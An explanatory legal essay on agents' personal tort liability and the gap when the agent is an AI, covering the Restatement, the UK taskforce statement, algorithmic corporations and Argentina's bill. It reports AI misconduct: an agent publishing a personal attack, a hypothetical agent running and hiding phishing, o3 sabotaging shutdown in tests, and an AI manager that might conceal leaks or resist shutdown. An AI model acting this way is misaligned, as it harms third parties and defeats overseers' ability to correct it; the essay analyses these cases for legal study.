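# Agents' personal liability for torts, and the gap when the agent is an AI

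## What is a human agent liable for, and what is lost when the agent is an AI?

In American law, a person (the agent) who commits a tort while acting for another person or firm (the principal) is personally liable for it. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which the victim can claim damages. A delivery driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist owes the cyclist damages, even if the driver was working at the time and driving the employer's van. Separate rules determine whether the employer is also liable.

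AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, now do some of the work that human agents do, such as booking, buying, negotiating, writing to strangers and running equipment. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) includes an incident from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had written and published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code was rejected. The operator had given the agent broad instructions and did not read the post before it was published. A human freelancer who published a defamatory post in those circumstances would be personally liable for it, but a victim cannot sue the AI agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person (an entity that can hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a corporation). How much victims lose as a result depends on how they benefited from the human agent's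 liability.

### The agent's liability and the principal's

The standard account of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though they don't have to. Its definition of agency, reprinted in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires the principal to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and requires the agent to agree to do so.

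The rule that applies to the driver is in §7.01. As an article in Business Law Today explains, an agent is liable to a third party harmed by the agent's tort, whether or not the agent was acting for the principal and whether or not the principal is also liable. In contract law, by contrast, an agent who signs for a principal whose identity the other side knows does not normally become a party to the contract, so if the deal goes bad the other side can sue only the principal.

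Under §7.02, however, the agent must have breached a duty the agent owed to the victim; breaching a duty owed only to the principal is not enough. Business Law Today gives the example of a basketball player's agent who negotiates a contract for the player's services and then carelessly fails to tell the player about it. If the other side loses money as a result, it cannot recover that money from the agent, because the agent's duty was to the player. Drivers, by contrast, owe a duty of care to everyone on the road. Courts find a duty to the victim most readily when the harm is physical. For purely financial loss, they restrict negligence claims to varying degrees and leave the parties to rely on their contracts, with exceptions for fraud and professional services.

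The principal may also be liable for the same harm. Under §7.04, a principal is liable for a tort it authorised beforehand or ratified afterwards. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a teaching summary, gives the example of hiring someone to fight a third person. Under §7.05, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent, as when a pizzeria gives its deliveries to a driver it knows drives blindfolded. This is direct liability, meaning liability for one's own fault, so a principal who took proper care is not liable on this basis.

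Section 7.07 sets a harsher rule for employers, called respondeat superior, which makes them liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. This is vicarious liability, meaning liability for another's tort without any fault of one's own, so an employer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee well. The employer is not liable if the employee was on a frolic, an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. The rule also covers only employees, and under §7.07 an agent counts as an employee if the principal directs how the work is done, or is entitled to direct it. As Gabison and Xian point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the rule ordinarily doesn't cover an independent contractor, who is free to choose how to do the job.

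An agent's personal liability matters even though the principal often pays. It gives the agent a reason to be careful even when the employer pays first, because the agent must reimburse a principal who did not authorise the wrong, as the textbook publisher Saylor Academy explains. It also gives the victim a second defendant, which helps when the employer is insolvent or disputes that the employee was on duty. If the principal is not liable at all, the agent may be the only defendant.

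### A flood that costs $400,000

Suppose a firm manages an office building and puts an agent in charge of the cooling system's valves. The agent carelessly opens the wrong one over a weekend and ruins $400,000 of stock in a ground-floor shop. The damage is physical, and a person running the valves owes the shop a duty of care, so §7.02 does not prevent a human agent from being liable to the shop. The firm itself was careful, did not authorise the act and has the money to pay. The agent, if human, owns $50,000.

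If this agent is an employee, the shop can sue both the employee and the firm. It collects $400,000 from the firm, which can then claim reimbursement from the employee but will get at most $50,000. If the firm were bankrupt with nothing left, the shop would collect only $50,000, from the employee.

If the agent is an independent contractor, the firm is not liable under respondeat superior. It is not liable under §7.05 either, because it was careful. The contractor owes the shop the full $400,000 but is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. The shop collects $50,000 and bears the other seven-eighths of the loss.

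If an AI agent operates the valves in the contractor's role, it receives a goal, such as a temperature to maintain, and works out the rest. The shop cannot sue the AI agent, and the firm was careful, so the shop collects nothing. It could have collected $50,000 from a human contractor. If the AI agent is instead in the employee's role, with the firm controlling how it does each task, one would expect the firm to pay $400,000 as before. But that depends on whether an AI agent can commit a tort for which the firm could be liable, a question that doesn't arise with a human employee.

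| At the valves | Whom the shop can sue | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | Employee and firm | $400,000 |
| Human contractor | Contractor | $50,000 |
| AI agent, employee's role | The firm, if an AI agent's conduct can count as a tort; otherwise neither | $400,000 or nothing |
| AI agent, contractor's role | Neither | Nothing |

The table leaves out claims against the developer who built or trained the AI system, which fall mostly under products liability. It also covers only cases where the firm runs the AI agent itself. If an outside company ran it as a service, the shop could sue that company, a legal person, for its own negligence.

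These figures show two gaps that are easy to confuse. The first is a missing defendant, which costs the shop $50,000 because it has nobody to sue in place of a human agent. The second is a missing tort, which can cost the shop $400,000 even when there is a solvent firm that could pay.

### Can there be a tort with nobody to commit it?

O'Keefe (2025) notes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a tort. Conduct is truly tortious only if the actor had a legal duty to violate, and current law places duties on persons, which AI agents are not. O'Keefe says that telling AI systems to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows or rocks to follow it. A firm sued over its AI agent's carelessness could therefore reply that the agent malfunctioned but was not careless in the legal sense. A court might get round this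 with a legal fiction, by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe accepts that this is possible but would prefer the law to give AI agents duties of their own.

This is a scholar's argument and no court has to accept it, but the Restatement supports it. Under comment e to §1.04, which Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent at common law, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt is not fully persuaded, because the second statement begins with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes, and because the comment relies on a single article and does not mention earlier scholarship that took the other side.

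DeMott, the Reporter who led the drafting of the Restatement, gives the fullest explanation of the comment in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. She reasons that an agent must be a person, able to hold legal rights and incur obligations. In her view, a program is not a person, so it belongs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If it malfunctions, the user is in the same position as with any other malfunctioning object.

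Classifying a program as a tool has both a drawback and a benefit for victims. A tool cannot commit a tort, so its user has none to answer for vicariously. But DeMott adds that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, even when neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction, so the user cannot escape liability by arguing that the program had departed from its task. DeMott was writing when the Restatement was new, about programs that transact within coded constraints. Yao, by contrast, writes about systems that plan their own intermediate steps, and compares an AI agent's unprompted departures from its task to a frolic.

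Yao's comparison has a drawback for victims. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employer is not liable, but the employee still is under §7.01. When an AI agent does the same, excusing the employer would leave neither employer nor agent liable. For these situations Yao turns to strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Without something like it, the analogy would preserve the employer's defence without the employee liability that made it tolerable.

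The most official treatment of the missing tort is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law applies to non-deliberate harm from AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. The law firm HSF Kramer described an earlier draft, on which the taskforce took comments until 13 February 2026. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, though judges are likely to consult it.

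The draft and the final text take the same position on vicarious liability. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the reasoning: one party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person that is itself liable for the harm, and an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. This goes a little further than O'Keefe's argument. Giving AI agents legal duties without making them persons would close the gap O'Keefe describes, but it would not be enough on the taskforce's reasoning, which requires a legal person.

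Some legal scholars, including two quoted by Kolt, conclude that agency law is the wrong body of law for AI. Simon Chesterman writes that agency stops being useful "at precisely the point where AI speed, autonomy, and opacity become most problematic". One of his reasons is that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond the agent's authority. That fits contracts better than torts, because hardly any employer authorises carelessness, yet employers are regularly held liable for it under §7.07. His stronger reason is that an agency relationship presumes that the AI system bears some responsibility of its own, which is another form of the missing-tort problem. Shawn Bayern objects that using agency law makes it harder than it needs to be for courts to deal with algorithms that do something unexpected, and that it creates ambiguities of its own.

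Kolt contrasts them with Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law suits AI well because it has always had to deal with agents who use their discretion and sometimes act against instructions. Scherer is right about the history. It explains why courts may find the comparison with employees attractive, but it does not create the duty that O'Keefe finds missing.

### How large the gap is

Losing the human agent as a defendant is, by itself, a modest loss, because human agents often can't pay the damages. Few employees could pay $400,000 for the flood. A court can order deductions from future wages, and a contractor may carry insurance or risk losing a licence, but liability still deters them less than the size of the harm would suggest. A precaution that cuts the chance of the flood by one percentage point prevents $4,000 of expected damage, yet a contractor with only $50,000 to lose has a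 financial reason to spend at most $500 on it, an eighth of that amount. With an AI agent that $500 falls to zero, and Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval could be made to work on such systems at all.

Direct liability still applies when the agent is an AI. Whoever puts an AI agent to work (the deployer) owes ordinary care to the people it might hurt, and a firm that connects an untested AI agent to its valves is negligent whatever the AI agent's legal status. Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to do harm commits the tort personally, as with any other tool. In the best-known chatbot case, which Desai and Riedl (2026) discuss in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline was responsible for what was on its own website, so the tribunal did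 not need to find that the chatbot was a person or had committed a tort.

The English statement preserves much more. An employee who misuses an AI system commits an ordinary tort, and Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) confirms that the employer can be vicariously liable for it. HSF Kramer's account of the draft statement adds that courts would be reluctant to treat an AI system's autonomous behaviour as breaking the chain of causation between a person's carelessness and the harm.

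The final text also has a new passage, described by Mishcon de Reya, on non-delegable duties. These are duties that a party cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm in question, even if allowing its use was not negligent. For a patient or an injured worker, this nearly replaces the vicarious liability that is lost when the agent is an AI. The shop under the leaking ceiling would first have to show that the building's manager owed it such a duty.

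The remaining case is the deployer who takes all reasonable care but whose AI still causes harm. This may not be rare, since AI as the taskforce defines it is autonomous, meaning that nobody determined the outputs in advance, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. According to HSF Kramer, the draft anticipates that courts will sometimes find a limit to the checking and monitoring that can reasonably be expected of a professional, and sometimes find that the professional should not have used AI at all. In the first kind of case there is no negligence, and under English law the victim generally bears the loss if there is no contract, whereas an employer would have been liable if a human employee had carelessly made the same mistake.

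So, on the reading that O'Keefe and the taskforce share, a firm that replaces an employee with an AI agent may become liable only for its own carelessness, rather than for every careless act in the course of the work. O'Keefe et al. (2025) call it "manifestly unjust" for AI agents to owe less than human agents in the same position, and quote the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the principle that substituting an AI agent for a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. In the building example, suppose a careless opening of the valve would happen once in a hundred years despite all reasonable supervision. With a human employee, the firm would expect to pay $4,000 a year in damages, whereas with an AI agent that makes the same mistake just as often, it would pay nothing and the shop downstairs would bear the $4,000.

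## Could an AI agent be made to answer for its own torts?

Suing a human agent is worthwhile because the agent owed the victim a duty and has assets to pay damages, and the risk of losing those assets makes agents more careful. An AI agent owes no duty and has no assets. Legislators could give it either one without the other. The narrowest of the main proposals would give AI agents only duties. A more ambitious one would put them in charge of companies that own property. Full legal personhood would go furthest, but lawmakers in Europe and Utah have rejected it.

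### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", meaning that it would attribute actions to the agents themselves and impose duties on them. Unlike a legal person, a legal actor needs no rights. The law already protects young children, people in comas, corpses and some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them, but duties without rights are much rarer. The one historical example they give is enslaved people, which they reject as a model. They also concede that societies may find it hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once those agents matter economically.

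O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents can already do enough to make a duty meaningful. An agent can read a legal rule, work out whether a planned action would break it and choose a different action. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Critics object that many torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, and that a computer program knows and intends nothing. Fraud, for example, usually requires knowing that a statement was false, or not caring whether it was true. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may be little more than a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI agent can have whether or not it has inner experience. More usefully, they add that courts can't look inside human minds either, and infer knowledge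 and intent from outward evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, its training and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A court could also adopt a rule that an AI agent knows whatever someone entered into it during the task. If none of this worked, legislators could write a parallel offence for AI agents that covered the same false statement without requiring the mental element.

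O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written-out reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its decision, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence than it looks. This matters less for negligence, which depends on how the conduct compares with what a reasonable person would have done and, at most, on what the actor knew. In the flood, the system's logs would record which readings the AI agent had when it opened the valve.

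O'Keefe calls this the Actual Approach, because the AI agent actually has the duty. The alternative, which O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe accepts that this approach is attractive because it needs no new legal category and resembles how lawyers already think about immunity. For example, they can ask whether the King of England acted unlawfully even if nobody can prosecute him. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, uses this approach. Its test is whether an AI model's conduct would have been negligent, or an intentional tort or crime, if an adult human of sound mind had engaged in it.

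O'Keefe's main objection is that the comparison fails when no human could have done what the AI did. An AI agent may soon deal with hundreds of people at once, hand work to copies of itself or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to say what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The fiction also can't handle laws written only for AI, because a human could not break them. These are good reasons to prefer actual duties in the long run, but they hardly matter in the flood case. A human could also have opened the valve, so a court could decide whether a careful person would have done so. For ordinary accidents, the two approaches should usually give the same answer.

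Giving the AI agent an actual duty would not quite be enough for American courts to hold the firm using it liable. Respondeat superior covers only agents who are employees, and under the Restatement's commentary, a program cannot be an agent. If a court or legislature also allowed a program to be an agent, the shop would collect its $400,000 from a firm that used the AI agent as an employee. It would still collect nothing if the AI agent had taken a contractor's place, because the AI agent would have no money to pay.

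O'Keefe and colleagues argue that because people design AI agents, the law can require designers to build agents that obey the law. This approach does not rely on damages to control the agents' behavior, much as a speed bump slows drivers without anyone having to fine them afterwards.

### A company that AI agents run

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI agents should have something to lose. They start from the rule in §7.01. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew about it in advance and could have prevented it by not doing it. AI agents, they argue, also make decisions that even a careful user cannot foresee or monitor, so the law needs a way to act on them directly.

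The difficulty is identifying which AI agent to act on. In the main example, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of cheap open-source agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say where the agent that approved the connection came from.

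A victim in this position has to find a human behind the AI agents, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of thin identity. The harder problem is thick identity. To influence the AI agents themselves, a penalty has to fall on a group of them that shares the same goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is happy as long as either gets her way, Anna can take the punishment while Betty keeps the proceeds, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be related in either way, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

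Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the company and discloses the ownership. The company can hold money and computing capacity, make contracts, sue and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. An act counts as the company's if it carries a signature made with that key or with a narrower permission derived from it. The manager might allow one AI agent to inspect settings and another to spend up to $100.
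3. Anyone dealing with the company checks the signature against a public registry.
4. If a signed act harms someone, the victim can sue the company. The company can't argue that an AI agent exceeded its instructions, because the law recognises nobody else who could have acted.

Under this scheme, Arbel and colleagues expect the company to work out for itself how many AI agents it contains and what each is trying to do, so nobody else has to. AI agents can't do anything without computing capacity, which the company owns. A manager that gave wide permissions to an AI agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would share control only with agents it trusted. Companies that got this wrong would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and plenty of ordinary companies survive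 for decades with serious internal conflicts. But the registry would help victims find a human owner even if the prediction were wrong.

In the flood example, an A-corp would take the contractor's place almost exactly. The shop would have to show that opening the valve was careless, but not that an AI agent can commit a tort, because the defendant would be a company and therefore a legal person. If the company owned $50,000, the shop would collect that amount.

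But the signature rule suits contracts better than accidents. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but an unsigned command can still send water through a ceiling. Arbel and colleagues recognise that accident victims never get a chance to check credentials, so they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered ones. A supplier of building controls could then make its valves reject unsigned commands.

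### Who bears the loss when the company runs out of money?

An A-corp could leave a victim worse off than a human employee would, because its owners would have limited liability and could lose only what they had invested. Suppose the management firm sets up its own A-corp with $50,000 and hires it to run the valves. The firm would have owed the shop $400,000 if a human employee had been doing that job, but with the A-corp it loses only $50,000 and the shop bears the other $350,000.

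Arbel and colleagues have several replies. Courts can already "pierce the veil", meaning hold owners personally liable, when a company has too little money, when its owners mix its assets with their own or when they use it to hide a fraud. Owners also remain liable for their own negligence and for wrongs they order. Making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing, and limited liability gives people a reason to register their AI agents. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners are escaping liability too easily.

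One of the cases they cite suggests that veil piercing would not protect the shop very well. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that the man behind the business had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that a lack of money to pay the victim was not enough, by itself, to make him personally liable. The argument about deterrence also leaves out compensation, since the shop's stock is ruined whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Compulsory insurance or minimum funding would address compensation more directly.

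Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argues that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think compulsory registration would instead make crimes easier to trace.

Roman law faced a similar question about slaves, whom it treated as property. Slaves could own nothing, and nobody could sue them, but many ran businesses for their masters. A master could set aside a fund, called the peculium, for a slave to trade with, and the slave's creditors could then sue the master up to its value. Writers on AI liability often cite the peculium as a model for a capped fund attached to an AI agent.

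But the cap applied to contracts. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to pay the damages in full or hand the slave over to the victim. The owner of an AI agent would lose very little by handing it over, because the owner could keep a copy. Without that option, the Roman rule would make the owner pay everything, which is nearly the opposite of the limited liability the peculium is usually cited to support.

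### Argentina's bill

Argentina may be the first country to try something like an A-corp. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss it in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Article 14 would require such a company to declare in its charter that it is automated and to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would answer with its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause. Victims would have a defendant and, it seems, would not need to prove that an AI agent can commit a tort, but they could recover only up to the value of the company's assets.

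Milei's public case for the bill is largely about attracting investment. In September he promised limited liability for AI companies, both at the United Nations and to business audiences in New York, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, had told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Even if he is right, limited liability leaves victims to bear any loss the company can't pay.

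The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under registered names, with assets that courts can seize. They accept that the objection has force against the Argentine bill, which has no registry of keys and does not require owners to identify themselves, so a victim might be unable to tell which company's AI agent caused the damage.

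Arbel and colleagues' answer addresses anonymity better than power, which seems to be Harari's larger concern. A registered company can still buy land, hire lobbyists and outspend its human competitors. To limit that, Arbel and colleagues rely on taxes and on voters' ability to restrict what such companies may do.

The original draft already involved humans more than the publicity suggested. Its most autonomous type of company needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. The promoter's liability would probably not help the victim of a flood several years later.

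El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August the government agreed to go further and amend the bill so that a human or a legal person is responsible for every automated company. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, spoke of making individuals responsible, but also said the aim was to have at least one suitable legal person on the managing body. If another company can fill that role, a victim may find that both it and the automated company are thinly funded.

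The proposal was still a bill on 27 September 2026, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (quoted from ABC Color's version of the EFE story, 2026).

### Full personhood

Making the AI agent itself a legal person would remove the need to build a company around it. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Lawrence Solum, 1992) was an early and influential paper on the idea. For Solum, whether something should be a legal person depends on which rights and duties it can and should have, and the answer can differ between kinds of entity. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. One difficulty was how it would pay if it broke its duties, and Solum suggested insurance. Personhood would allow an AI agent to own property, but somebody would still have to provide it.

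In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Experts in AI, robotics and law signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

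Since 2024, a Utah statute has barred the state's government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property or serving as company directors. Utah's ban would not obviously prevent the narrower proposals, because a legal actor has no rights and the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Ohio's bill would probably prevent A-corps, because it would keep AI systems out of management.

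### Would a penalty change what an AI agent does?

Giving an AI agent duties and assets would make it more careful only if it responded to the threat of losing those assets, and Kolt doubts that it would. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argue in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that damages can deter a robot only if someone has designed it to take them into account. An AI agent does not enjoy spending money or worry about being poor.

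Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties could influence an AI agent even if it doesn't want anything. Nearly every goal takes money and computing capacity, so an agent that is good at reaching its goal will avoid losing them. Bacteria similarly move towards nutrients and away from toxins, without our having to assume that they want anything. Arbel and colleagues have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their decisions as the legal penalties change.

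The simulation is evidence that models take penalties into account when told about them. It is much weaker evidence that an AI agent running valves would connect a careless decision with a court judgment three years later, when its owner may have replaced it. An AI agent with one short task has even less reason to avoid a judgment, because the company's money is no use to it once the task is finished.

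Arbel and colleagues also concede in a footnote that an AI manager and the company's owner may want different things, and that the owner could take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. An AI manager that expected this would have little reason to protect the assets. They suggest that owners might pay a good AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for the AI's own goals.

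That would give the AI manager a reason to avoid paying damages, but it might then put protecting its budget ahead of doing its job. It might keep a valve closed when it should be open, or conceal a leak that could lead to a claim. It might also resist being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off.

AI models have already resisted shutdown in experiments. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

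Arbel and colleagues think an A-corp could reduce this resistance. If AI agents came to treat the company's survival as their own, they would have less reason to object when someone switched off a single copy. Arbel and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, because a copy might care about itself as well. Tying the agents' survival to the company's also makes closing the company, the heaviest penalty a court could impose on it, harder to use, because its AI managers would have more reason to prevent that than anything else. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can at least see and seize a registered company's assets, and that a lawful way to make money gives AI agents less reason to break the rules.

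Damages against an A-corp would also fall on its human owner, who does care about money. But an owner with only $50,000 at stake has as little financial reason to pay for precautions as the human contractor did. That would change only if the company held more money or the owner were personally liable for damages the company couldn't pay.

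## Should those who use AI agents, or those who build them, be liable instead?

An A-corp would be a new kind of defendant, and would probably have little money. The companies that use and build AI agents are already legal persons, and many could easily pay for the damage from a flood. Victims can sue them under ordinary tort law, but usually have to prove that somebody was careless.

### What a victim can do now

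In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, the passenger in the Air Canada case, had just lost a grandmother and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could fly first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within a week and was still arguing with the airline in February. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

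Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument would be poor even if made about a human employee. The tribunal member understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

Moffatt won because the tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The evidence for that finding was thin. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal member relied on the fact that the chatbot's answer was wrong and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot. An airline that presented good test records might have won.

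An American victim could make a similar claim against a deployer, by analogy with the rule in §7.05 on careless selection and supervision. Suppose a leak sensor would cost the firm with the valves $1,000 a year and prevent half of all floods. If one $400,000 flood is expected every hundred years, the sensor would prevent $2,000 of damage a year on average. A court could well find the firm negligent for not installing it.

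The shop might also sue the developer under products liability. American sellers are liable without fault for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. But an AI agent that opens the wrong valve is usually running exactly the software its developer released, so the shop would have to show that the design itself was defective. In many states, that means identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the flood.

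Software makers have largely escaped such claims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, attributes this partly to the difficulty of saying what care a programmer owes, and partly to contracts in which customers accept software as it is. Those contracts would not bind the shop, which never signed one. Courts may be growing more receptive to such claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead.

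For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective AI systems and eases the claimant's burden of proof, as Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes. A court can presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The directive would not help the shop, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, but a tenant in the same building whose own furniture was ruined could claim.

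California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker calls the statute narrow and notes that it does not create strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A defendant could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI agent would do, which may often be much the same as arguing that the agent acted on its own.

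### When everyone was careful

If the firm installs the sensor, it has taken reasonable care, but half the floods still happen. Those remaining floods cost $2,000 a year on average, and the shop bears that loss.

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives a more troubling example. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing. Reasonable care by the user would neither prevent nor detect the fraud. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have stopped it, and there may not have been one.

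Weil also complains that courts ask only narrow questions about care. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

The choice between negligence and strict liability can decide whether a firm uses an AI agent. Suppose the agent saves the firm $1,500 a year in energy, after the cost of the sensor, compared with an old thermostat that never floods anybody. Under negligence, the firm would use the agent and keep the $1,500, while the shop would lose $2,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the $2,000, so it would keep the old thermostat.

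### Making the deployer liable

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposes treating the AI as an employee. Lior compares AI with products, animals and slaves, among other things, and concludes that agency is the best analogy because it leads naturally to respondeat superior. The shop would then collect $400,000 even from a careful firm, if the court also accepted an AI agent's conduct as wrongful.

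Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid that proviso in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the people and organisations behind an AI system owe the duties, and that the law should judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care, since AI has no intentions. How much this helps the shop depends on whose conduct the court examines. If the firm only has to reduce risks to a reasonable level, a careful firm still pays nothing. If the AI agent has to handle the valve as a careful person would, the firm pays whenever the agent falls short. Only the second reading fully fits their principle that replacing a human agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

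Lior's analogy also carries over the distinction between employees and contractors, which depends on how much control the firm has over the work. If courts applied this test mechanically, a firm that told its AI agent which valve to turn would owe the shop $400,000, while a firm that set a target temperature and stopped watching would owe nothing. Firms could then reduce their liability by supervising less. This is less of a problem with human contractors because they are liable themselves, at least up to the value of what they own.

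One reply is that a deployer is always entitled to control an AI agent, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. That would make nearly every AI agent an employee. But this overstates the power of a small business that rents a model over the internet, because the developer trained the model and can change it overnight. A simpler rule would make a business liable because it chose to use the AI agent for profit, regardless of how closely it supervised the agent. American law already has a similar rule for unusually dangerous jobs such as blasting, where a client can't escape liability by hiring a contractor.

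The control problem also affects negligence claims, though less severely. Loose supervision may itself be careless, but the more open-ended the task, the harder it is to show that anyone should have foreseen a particular accident.

### Making the developer liable

Kolt would place liability on whoever can best prevent the harm and pay for it. For the flood, that might be the firm, which could install a sensor, or the developer, which could train the model to check pressure readings before opening anything. Often it will be both. The principle is sensible, but courts would have to apply it case by case, with each company hiring experts to argue that the other should be liable.

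The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would set the order of liability in advance. Weil, who helped design the Senate version, S 358, explains how it would work. The victim would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human did the same, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. For torts that depend on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the knowledge or intent the court would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer showed otherwise.

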